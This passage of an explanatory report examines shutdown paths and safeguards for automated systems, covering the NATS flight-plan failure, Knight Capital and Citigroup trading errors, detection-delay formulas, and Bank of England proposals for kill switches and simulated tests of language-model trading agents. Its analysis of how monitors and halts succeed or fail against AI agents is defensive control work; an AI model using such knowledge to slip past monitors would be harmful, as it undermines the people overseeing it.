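NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to enter 80% of the system's normal load by hand during the seven busiest months. If the extra staff could prevent the whole £75–100 million loss, a failure on that scale would have to happen once every seven to nine years for the plan to pay for itself. NATS also expected more typing errors, and the panel accepted that the plan was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

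NATS had little financial reason to pay for more protection. It expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 delay targets, while the CAA panel estimated that airlines lost about £65 million. Most of the loss fell on others, as it did with the shop that stocked too few machine parts. The panel recommended stronger incentives for NATS to provide a reliable service, but not unlimited liability, which it thought would be out of proportion to the company's revenue.

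Diverse software is expensive because a company has to develop, connect and check every version. NATS uses it for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic company that used it for flight plans. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made writing programs much cheaper and that people are again experimenting with multiple versions. But different models often make the same errors, so the versions they write may still fail together.

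More parts also create more ways to fail. If a voting program fails once in 10,000 uses, it adds 100 failures per million, about twice as many as the two units had together in the opening example. A system that stops whenever two programs disagree will stop more often than a single program would. If each program is wrong once in 1,000 uses, the pair disagrees almost twice in 1,000. In Amazon's outage of October 2025, the fault arose because several copies of one program, run for resilience, interfered with each other.

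Efforts to prevent disagreements can make the versions less diverse. For example, designers may prescribe intermediate results so that a voter can compare them, which pushes every programmer towards the same method. Knight and Leveson report that the UCLA programs had to share the same internal data so that a failed version could recover from the others. Programmers still added their own variables, which caused a disagreement between versions.

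Despite these problems, diversity is still useful, though it is better suited to small, critical functions where the outputs are easy to compare and the system can stop safely if they disagree. For larger systems, adding a different kind of check may be cheaper than writing a second version. In 2023, a check that an aircraft must enter UK airspace before leaving it, together with a way to set the faulty plan aside, would have kept the other flight plans moving.

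## What can a separate shutdown path guarantee?

A chemical plant's control system might hold the pressure in a reactor near 8 bar by adjusting the flow of feed. If the pressure gauge sticks, the system can keep adding feed while the real pressure climbs. Many plants therefore have a second system, with its own gauge, logic and valve, that cuts off the feed at, say, 12 bar. It can be much simpler than the first because it doesn't have to run the reactor or diagnose the fault. Many reactors are safe once the feed stops, so its task is also easier than that of the NATS backup, which had to keep flight plans moving.

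### How engineers grade a safety system

*Functional safety* (BSI, 2017) is the British edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems. It grades a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails to act when needed. The lowest grade, safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), covers probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each higher grade, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats the standard as good practice and places functions that reduce a risk tenfold or less below SIL 1.

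The grade applies to the whole path from gauge to valve. Suppose the gauge fails on 0.4% of demands, the logic on 0.1% and the valve on 1%. Together they fail on about 1.5%, which earns SIL 1. The weakest part is often one that sits idle, because a stuck valve may give no sign until the next test. For rare faults of this kind,

probability of failure on demand ≈ fault rate × time between tests / 2.

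A valve that sticks once in 50 years on average and is tested every year has a 1% chance of being stuck when it is needed. Testing it every three months lowers that chance to 0.25%.

If the path depends on a person who reads an alarm and presses a button, that person is part of the safety system. HSE guidance puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the right action at 1 in 10, even in a well-designed system. Adding an operator to the path above raises its failure probability from 1.5% to about 11%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

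A separate shutdown path keeps a single fault in the control system from both causing a danger and disabling the protection against it. But as with the duplicate control units described earlier, even a few faults shared by the two systems can account for most of the remaining failures.

Complete separation is rare, however. Both gauges may connect to the vessel through the same pipe, because every extra opening is another place for a leak, but a clog in that pipe can then affect both readings. The same technicians may calibrate both systems, since few plants can afford two maintenance teams. A shared power supply is less of a problem if the safety valve has a spring that closes it when the power fails.

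Poor maintenance can defeat even a well-separated system. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London after its gauge stuck. A separate switch should have stopped the filling, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The people who installed and ran the switch had not understood that the padlock was necessary. The resulting explosion injured 43 people.

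### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's failure to the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

In July 2012 a technician copied new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the function. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

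When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, which sent out orders nonstop. Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight had several controls that might have helped:

- The unexplained positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked the limit to the program sending the orders. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed it in less than a second.
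- Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitor, but it did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- A price cap on orders did not cover these ones, because they had arrived before the market opened.
- Starting at 8:01 a.m., 97 automatic emails named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

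Knight also had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but it did not cover this program. Staff had no rule for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

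*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives the commonly quoted figure of $440 million for Knight's loss. That averages about $163,000 a second over 45 minutes, so Knight would have reached a $5 million loss limit in about 31 seconds. The SEC puts the loss at more than $460 million, and at that rate Knight would have reached the limit in about 29 seconds.

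Both times are probably too short, because Knight took some of the loss later, when it disposed of the shares, and its first trades moved prices less than later ones did. If the loss grew with the square of time, reaching $5 million would have taken almost five minutes. Stopping then would still have prevented most of the damage. But a position limit would have worked sooner, because a firm can count the shares it has bought without waiting for their prices to move.

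### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had more limits than Knight, and its limits blocked orders automatically. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a London trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the value field. This created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. A price feed was down, so the program multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price. The trader checked the value on the screen, saw −58,000,000 and took it for the intended sale.

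Limits that the trader could not override removed $248 billion of the orders. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings came from these hard limits. The trader overrode all the other warnings with one click, then clicked OK on a box that gave the remaining total as about $196 billion. The selling program rejected another $7 billion. While it worked through the rest, its own controls suspended orders worth $163 billion.

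A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion, but the London desk had none. At the start of the pandemic, Citigroup staff had also loosened a control that suspended selling in a stock once its price had moved too far. They raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistake.

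Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders.

The trader discovered the error at 9:07 a.m. on a separate risk screen, which showed a rapidly growing short position (more shares sold than owned) of $800 million instead of the expected positive figure of about $1.1 billion. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after selling began. The second team emailed its warning 20 minutes later.

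By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, at an eventual loss of $48 million. The sales were less than 1% of the $189 billion sent for sale, because the program was spreading the orders over the day. The slow pace probably prevented more damage than the monitoring did. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

| Part of the shutdown path | Chemical plant | Knight | Citigroup |
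|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A separate gauge | A position monitor that lagged in heavy trading | A separate risk screen, which the trader checked after ten minutes |
| Logic | A controller with a fixed limit | Staff who had to know the limit already | The trader |
| Valve | A valve that closes automatically | No link from the position limit to the order program | A manual cancellation, which took several attempts |

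Both firms therefore had a way to see the problem, but they relied on people to stop it. HSE's figure of 1 in 10 is for a well-designed system, and a list of 711 warnings was not well designed.

### What the rules require

The SEC's 2010 market access rule, which Knight broke, still sets the main US duties for brokers. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed its preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. It must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule doesn't explicitly require a kill switch, a control that stops a firm's activity until people restart it, although many exchanges offer one. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

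EU rules that took effect in 2018 are more specific. Firms that use trading algorithms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated person turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Venues must have a similar power over their members' orders. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

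The limit on repeated trades could have stopped Knight's old function if the counter ran outside the faulty program. But firms choose most of the limits themselves. Citigroup had set its hard limit on the value of each stock in a basket at $2 billion, and cut it to $250 million three days after the mistake. Unlike IEC 61511, neither set of rules grades a firm's controls by their probability of failure, so a firm can have every required control without knowing how often they would all fail together.

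### The race between drift and detection

A shutdown path that reacts to trouble has to finish before the trouble becomes serious. Nagaraj and Lee express this as

average detection delay + reaction time < escape time,

where the escape time is how long the system takes to drift out of its safe range. If a trading program is $20 million below its position limit and adds $1 million a second, its escape time is 20 seconds.

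The detection delay depends on how often a monitor checks the system and how much it learns each time:

average detection delay = Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / I),

where Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerated false-alarm level, and I measures how clearly one check separates bad behaviour from good. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, α is 0.001 and I is 0.2, so the monitor needs about 35 checks to be sure enough to act. At ten checks a second, that takes 3.5 seconds. A reaction time of 0.05 seconds brings the total to 3.55, well within an escape time of 20 seconds. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes. The longest interval that satisfies the condition is 0.57 seconds.

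Raising α to 0.01 cuts the delay by a third, but more false alarms then stop the system when nothing is wrong. Operators also need a time margin because the system moves partly at random. In the model, if detection and reaction take exactly as long as the average escape, the system leaves its safe range in at least half of cases.

Citigroup's trader took about ten minutes to notice the mistake and another three and a half to cancel the order. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, so even an instant cancellation at 9:07 would have come too late to prevent that fall. A limit on the whole basket would have rejected the order before any selling began.

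### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions leave no time to react at all. Nagaraj and Lee consider actions that are complete the moment they begin and cannot be reversed, such as a transfer of money. If such an action occurs at random at an average rate Λ, the chance of at least one within time T is

P = 1 − e^(−ΛT).

At 0.001 a day over 250 days, this comes to about 22%. Adding monitors, checking more often or giving staff more authority to intervene does not reduce the chance, because the monitor detects the action only after it is over. The remedy is to lower Λ by removing the program's ability to take the action, for example by revoking an AI customer-service agent's permission to make payments. If that eliminates nine-tenths of the cases, the chance drops to about 2.5%.

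The result depends on the assumption that nothing done while the system runs can change Λ. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a confirmation step or a settlement delay breaks this assumption. They count both as prevention because somebody has to build them in beforehand. They also count a hard pre-trade limit as prevention, even though it checks every order while the system runs. The result therefore shows that watching alone can't stop an instant action, but it is not an argument against automatic checks at the moment of action.

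The assumption also rules out useful warning signs. Suppose the dangerous actions happen only during ten-minute episodes of visibly odd behaviour, and are equally likely at any point in an episode. A monitor that halts the program one minute into each episode removes nine-tenths of the exposure, which again lowers the chance from 22% to about 2.5%. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a halt cannot reduce the rate in this way.

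The formula also gives only the chance of at least one such action, not the total harm. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second. A stop after 30 seconds would have missed about 44,000 trades but prevented almost 4 million more.

Financial trades are somewhat easier to undo than the model assumes. Shares bought in the US change hands one business day after the trade, which leaves time to find errors before the money moves. But the trade is binding as soon as it is made, so the delay helps only if the other side agrees to a correction or an exchange cancels the trade.

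After the crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. This helped many small investors whose shares had sold for almost nothing. But someone who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price got no relief, and cancellations could hurt buyers who had helped to steady the market. Suppose a firm bought a share for $15 that had been worth $40, then resold it for $30. Cancelling only the purchase leaves the firm owing a share that it has to buy back at about $40, which turns its $15 gain into a $10 loss.

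A firm that fears this outcome has good reason to stop buying in a crash. Regulators approved clearer cancellation rules later in 2010 so that traders would know in advance which trades might be cancelled. When Knight failed in 2012, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight had to honor almost all of its trades.

### What remains after a stop

When Knight's program stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The two sides nearly balanced, so a 5% fall in the market would have cost Knight only about $17 million. But Knight's trades had raised the prices of many shares it bought and lowered the prices of many it sold, and it lost money as those prices returned to normal. Its final loss was about 7% of the combined positions. Knight sold the positions to Goldman Sachs at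 a discount and needed a $400 million rescue within days.

The kill function that the EU requires would not have solved this problem, because it cancels only orders that have not yet traded. It can even leave a correctly working strategy half finished. Suppose a market maker has sold $50 million of futures and is about to buy the matching shares when somebody triggers the kill function. Until it can buy the shares, the market maker loses $500,000 for every 1% the market rises.

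A partial shutdown blocks orders that add risk but still accepts orders that reduce existing positions. The firm needs a reliable record of what it owns to do this, which Knight's staff did not have during the failure. Many exchanges can send firms a separate copy of their completed trades, which a shutdown system can use to calculate positions without relying on the faulty program. The firm still has to choose between selling quickly, which moves prices again, and waiting, which leaves it exposed for longer.

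A stop also removes the firm's offers from the market. Other market makers can usually replace them on an ordinary day, but not when many firms' automatic stops trigger at once, as happened in May 2010.

Customers also need another provider when a system shuts down. Knight told brokers to send their orders to other firms. In August 2023, the airlines that relied on NATS had no alternative, so a stop that was safe for aircraft in the air still stranded many passengers.

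## Who can order a stop, and how can safeguards be tested in advance?

NATS could restrict traffic throughout UK airspace on its own authority when its flight-planning system failed in August 2023. In other sectors, several bodies share the power to order a stop, and some automated systems can be stopped only by the company that runs them.

### Who holds the power in each sector

| Sector | Who can order a stop | What the order does not reach |
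|---|---|---|
| US share trading | Exchanges, automatically; the SEC can suspend one share for up to 10 business days, or all share trading for up to 90 days unless the President disapproves | Foreign crypto exchanges and most currency trading |
| Air traffic | The FAA in the US; national providers such as NATS in Europe, where Eurocontrol assigns slots | An airline's own crew-scheduling software |
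| Roads | Police and road authorities close streets; a permit authority can ban a robotaxi fleet; the operator can recall its cars | Navigation apps, which can keep sending drivers to nearby streets |
| Logistics | Each company stops its own orders and lorries; port authorities can close a port | Every other company's orders |

In Britain the FCA supervises share exchanges and can require them to suspend trading in a share. For the later steps, the Bank of England oversees the clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller, the depository that transfers the securities, and the operators of payment systems (Bank of England, 2026). The depository settles over £1 trillion of transactions a day. Stopping it would keep trades from completing, but traders could go on making new ones.

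The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, works more slowly, which suits a danger that builds up over months. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank would normally raise a concern with the firms involved and then speak to regulators.

Permit authorities are slow too. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, three weeks after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Such an order can keep a fleet off the road for months, but it comes too late to clear a blocked junction. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo itself decided when to suspend service, while dispatchers waited on its hotline. Since July 2026, a California law has let emergency officials send an operator the boundaries of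 an area, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. But a car waiting for an answer from remote staff may still be unable to move.

### Failures that cross sectors

Most of these powers do not extend to a failure at a shared supplier. In July 2024 only CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file, and in October 2025 only Amazon's engineers could restore DynamoDB's address. An exchange or an aviation authority could have stopped activity in its own sector, but that would not have fixed the cause.

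Governments have emergency coordinators. In a British emergency, one department takes the lead, and ministers meet officials and agencies in a crisis committee called COBR. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also lets ministers make emergency regulations that cover transport, energy, communications and the supply of money. No government used that power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and drafting regulations takes far longer than a market crash. In the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates efforts to protect critical infrastructure, but its emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies.

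So no one in either country has a ready way to halt linked programs in several sectors within minutes. A body that knows how the sectors depend on each other and can quickly reach the people who control each system would probably help more than a single stop button. The button would be a poor solution because a pause that is harmless for share trading can spoil food or strand an ambulance.

Britain's critical third parties regime gives financial regulators powers over suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) notes that the Treasury designated five further suppliers on 17 November. The committee expects the regime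 to only partly address some risks from advanced AI. The regime also exists to protect finance, so an airline that uses the same cloud provider benefits only incidentally.

### What the authorities proposed in 2026

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a new safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that could slow or halt all trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also asked whether key firms need completely separate backup systems that take over when the main ones fail, and whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions. She based the last idea on Power Banking, which Ukraine launched in 2022 to keep bank services available during blackouts.

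These were questions, although headlines soon made them sound firmer. By late November some had moved further than others:

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Market-wide breaker or kill switch for AI trading | Under study; the committee says authorities still need to assess whether system-level safeguards are adequate |
| Separate fail-over systems | An expectation that all firms have credible back-ups, with switching to a separate environment as one option |
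| One institution taking over another's functions | Under study; the Bank and industry are identifying the minimum payment and market activities that must continue |
| Stronger management of cyber risk | Under consultation since 19 November |
| A Systemic Resilience Council of senior Bank and industry staff | Planned |
| Reports from firms on the suppliers they depend on | Adopted, starting on 18 March 2027 |

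A kill switch for AI trading would be harder to design than an ordinary halt, which a 7% price fall can trigger whatever its cause. Before using the switch, someone would have to establish within minutes that faulty AI was the cause, whereas regulators took almost five months to reconstruct the crash of May 2010. Stopping every program with a learned component would avoid the diagnosis, but it would also remove many of the market makers, since most of the programs in the AFM's Dutch study had such a component.

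A narrower switch could stop only the agents running on one faulty model, if each order carried a label naming the model. EU trading records already identify the algorithm behind an order, but not any language model the algorithm consults. The Financial Policy Committee wants something similar for consumers' agents, so that investigators can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions.

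To substitute for another bank, a bank needs an accurate, recent record of the other's accounts, stored where the original failure can't affect it. If both banks run the same vulnerable software, a cyber attack may disable the substitute too.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, opened a consultation on 10 June on sound practices for adopting AI. It said agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. By November there were 12 practices, covering subjects such as management oversight, testing and incident management, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), which doesn't say whether the text is final. FSB practices aren't binding until national authorities write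 them into their own rules, and the subjects listed mostly concern how a single firm manages its own AI.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, and recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of the year. The Bank rejected the criticism in April, saying it was already running scenario analysis and, with foreign partners, simulating herding among trading agents. The Insider, a Russian news site, adds that the Bank's letter described building AI scenarios into its tests of cyber and operational resilience. In November, a month before the deadline, the Bank was still adapting those tests, and the committee's record shows no completed stress test devoted to AI.

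### Testing the halt itself

Large US trading firms must take part in at least one industry-wide test of the market-wide halt each year. They confirm that their systems can receive the messages that stop and restart trading, and can send orders afterwards. These tests can reveal a broken connection or a slow manual step, such as the conference calls that delayed the futures halts in March 2020. They can't reveal a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt, because no money is at risk in a test.

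Nor can a few successful tests prove high reliability. If a safeguard works in all n independent tests, the highest failure probability still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large n.

If a safeguard passes ten annual tests without a failure, its failure probability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the probability is below 1 in 100 takes 299 tests without a failure, and the count restarts after any significant software change. Exchanges therefore need automated tests of the individual parts as well as the yearly rehearsal.

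### Exercises in which firms learn what others did

Suppose ten funds each need £1 billion in a crisis and plan to borrow it from banks. Each plan looks sound when tested separately. But the banks together will lend only £6 billion, so each fund has to raise the remaining £400 million by selling government bonds. Those sales, £4 billion in all, lower bond prices and may leave every fund needing more cash.

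A multi-round exercise is meant to find such conflicts. Firms say how they would respond to a shock, the organiser adds up the responses, and the firms revise their plans in response. The Bank of England ran one with about 50 firms, using an imagined ten-day market shock, and published its findings in November 2024. It found that some funds had expected more lending than the banks were willing to provide.

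Breeden said that AI makes such exercises more important. But they are poorly suited to testing fast programs, because people describe over weeks what they think they would do, whereas a trading agent may respond in seconds in a way its owner did not expect. Firms could reduce this problem by running their real programs on the organiser's prices in each round. Even then, two or three rounds would miss a feedback loop that needs 50 rounds to become dangerous.

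### Breaking things on purpose

Software engineers can test a safeguard by deliberately causing the fault it is supposed to handle, a method called fault injection. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A careful test starts with a measure of normal service, such as completed orders per minute. Engineers then inject a fault into a small share of the traffic, compare that share with untouched traffic, and stop the test if customers start to suffer.

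A test's result depends on which fault the testers choose. If they had shut down the main NATS flight-planning system, the backup would probably have taken over correctly and the pair would have passed. Only a flight plan with the wrong combination of waypoints would have exposed the error that both systems shared.

A test's result also depends on the system's load and how long the fault lasts. At its normal load, the overloaded service described earlier recovers from a half-second fault but not from a three-second one. At a quiet hour, with a third of that load, it recovers from both. An engineer who tested only short faults at night would wrongly conclude that the service is safe. A longer fault at normal load would reveal the problem but could also bring down the service, so that test belongs on a separate copy of the system that receives realistic traffic. Air traffic managers and exchanges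 have even more reason to use simulators or closed hours, because they can't limit a live fault to 1% of aircraft or trades.

### Simulated markets of language-model agents

Hall called in 2024 for trading systems to be tested in "multi-agent sandbox environments", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. Project Logos is an official attempt at a related kind of test. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

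BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market with two kinds of portfolio manager, one following fixed rules and the other using a language model. Researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide their money among assets and respond to limits over time, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The project's poster adds two aims, to try out interventions and to examine whether the agents amplify stress. Breeden mentioned one possible intervention, which is to include public policy goals in the agents' objectives.

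BIS had published no results from Logos by late August, and Business Quarter still described the project as work in progress on 27 November. Its planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report, so it is unlikely to certify any particular safeguard.

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes an earlier academic simulation of a share market with a persistent order book, partly filled orders and dividends. Its language-model traders received different strategies, information and starting wealth, and explained each decision in words. They consistently followed their assigned strategies, which makes experiments easier to control. But a simulated crash may therefore reflect the instructions more than the model.

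Simulated agents could help test whether traders sell earlier when they know that a price threshold will trigger a halt, a question that real halts have left open. Researchers could run the same price shock many times with and without a halt, and tell the agents about the threshold in only some of the runs. Earlier selling by the informed agents would be evidence of this "magnet effect". The result might not carry over to other programs, though. In Logos, Anand and colleagues simulated a fund in which learning programs and language models behaved very differently under the same conditions. Logos also concerns portfolio managers, so it won't show how market makers react within a second.

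### Are the existing rules enough?

Technology-neutral rules apply to an activity whatever tool a firm uses for it. A limit on order size applies equally to orders from a person, a ten-line program or a language model, and it won't become obsolete when a new kind of model appears. A firm also can't easily blame the machine. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate when its automated scoring system flagged people for fraud. The data protection authority rejected that defence because the tax authority had chosen to use the system.

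Limited adoption is another reason to wait. Business Quarter reports that in a survey the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. About 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. But these are shares of firms, and a few large firms could account for a lot of trading.

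In support of new rules, Reed and colleagues, whose research had funding from Microsoft, argue that regulation assumes a firm can foresee and control its risks. With an AI agent, the model's developer or the company that adapted it has much of the knowledge needed to do this. Careful monitoring can even count against a firm, because it produces evidence that the firm knew about a problem. Reed and colleagues also point out that the tools for protecting the financial system as a whole focus on human failure, not on failures that arise when agents interact.

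Human supervision won't fill that gap for long. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of an expert group expected that keeping a person in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. Breeden called it unrealistic to do so for every action. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking one day's actions takes more than 33 hours.

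Technology-neutral rules seem adequate for stopping one firm's program, if regulators require automatic limits. They are weaker when every firm follows them and the combined result is still dangerous. A regulator could address this without singling out AI by requiring any firm with a large share of trading to submit its programs to joint tests.

Rules for AI can also leave out what happens after a stop. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend it when they have reason to think it may present a risk. From December 2027, this duty is due to apply to safety components used in managing road traffic, among other systems. A city that switches off a traffic-light controller that uses machine learning still needs another way to run the lights, such as a fixed timetable that staff have already tested at rush hour.
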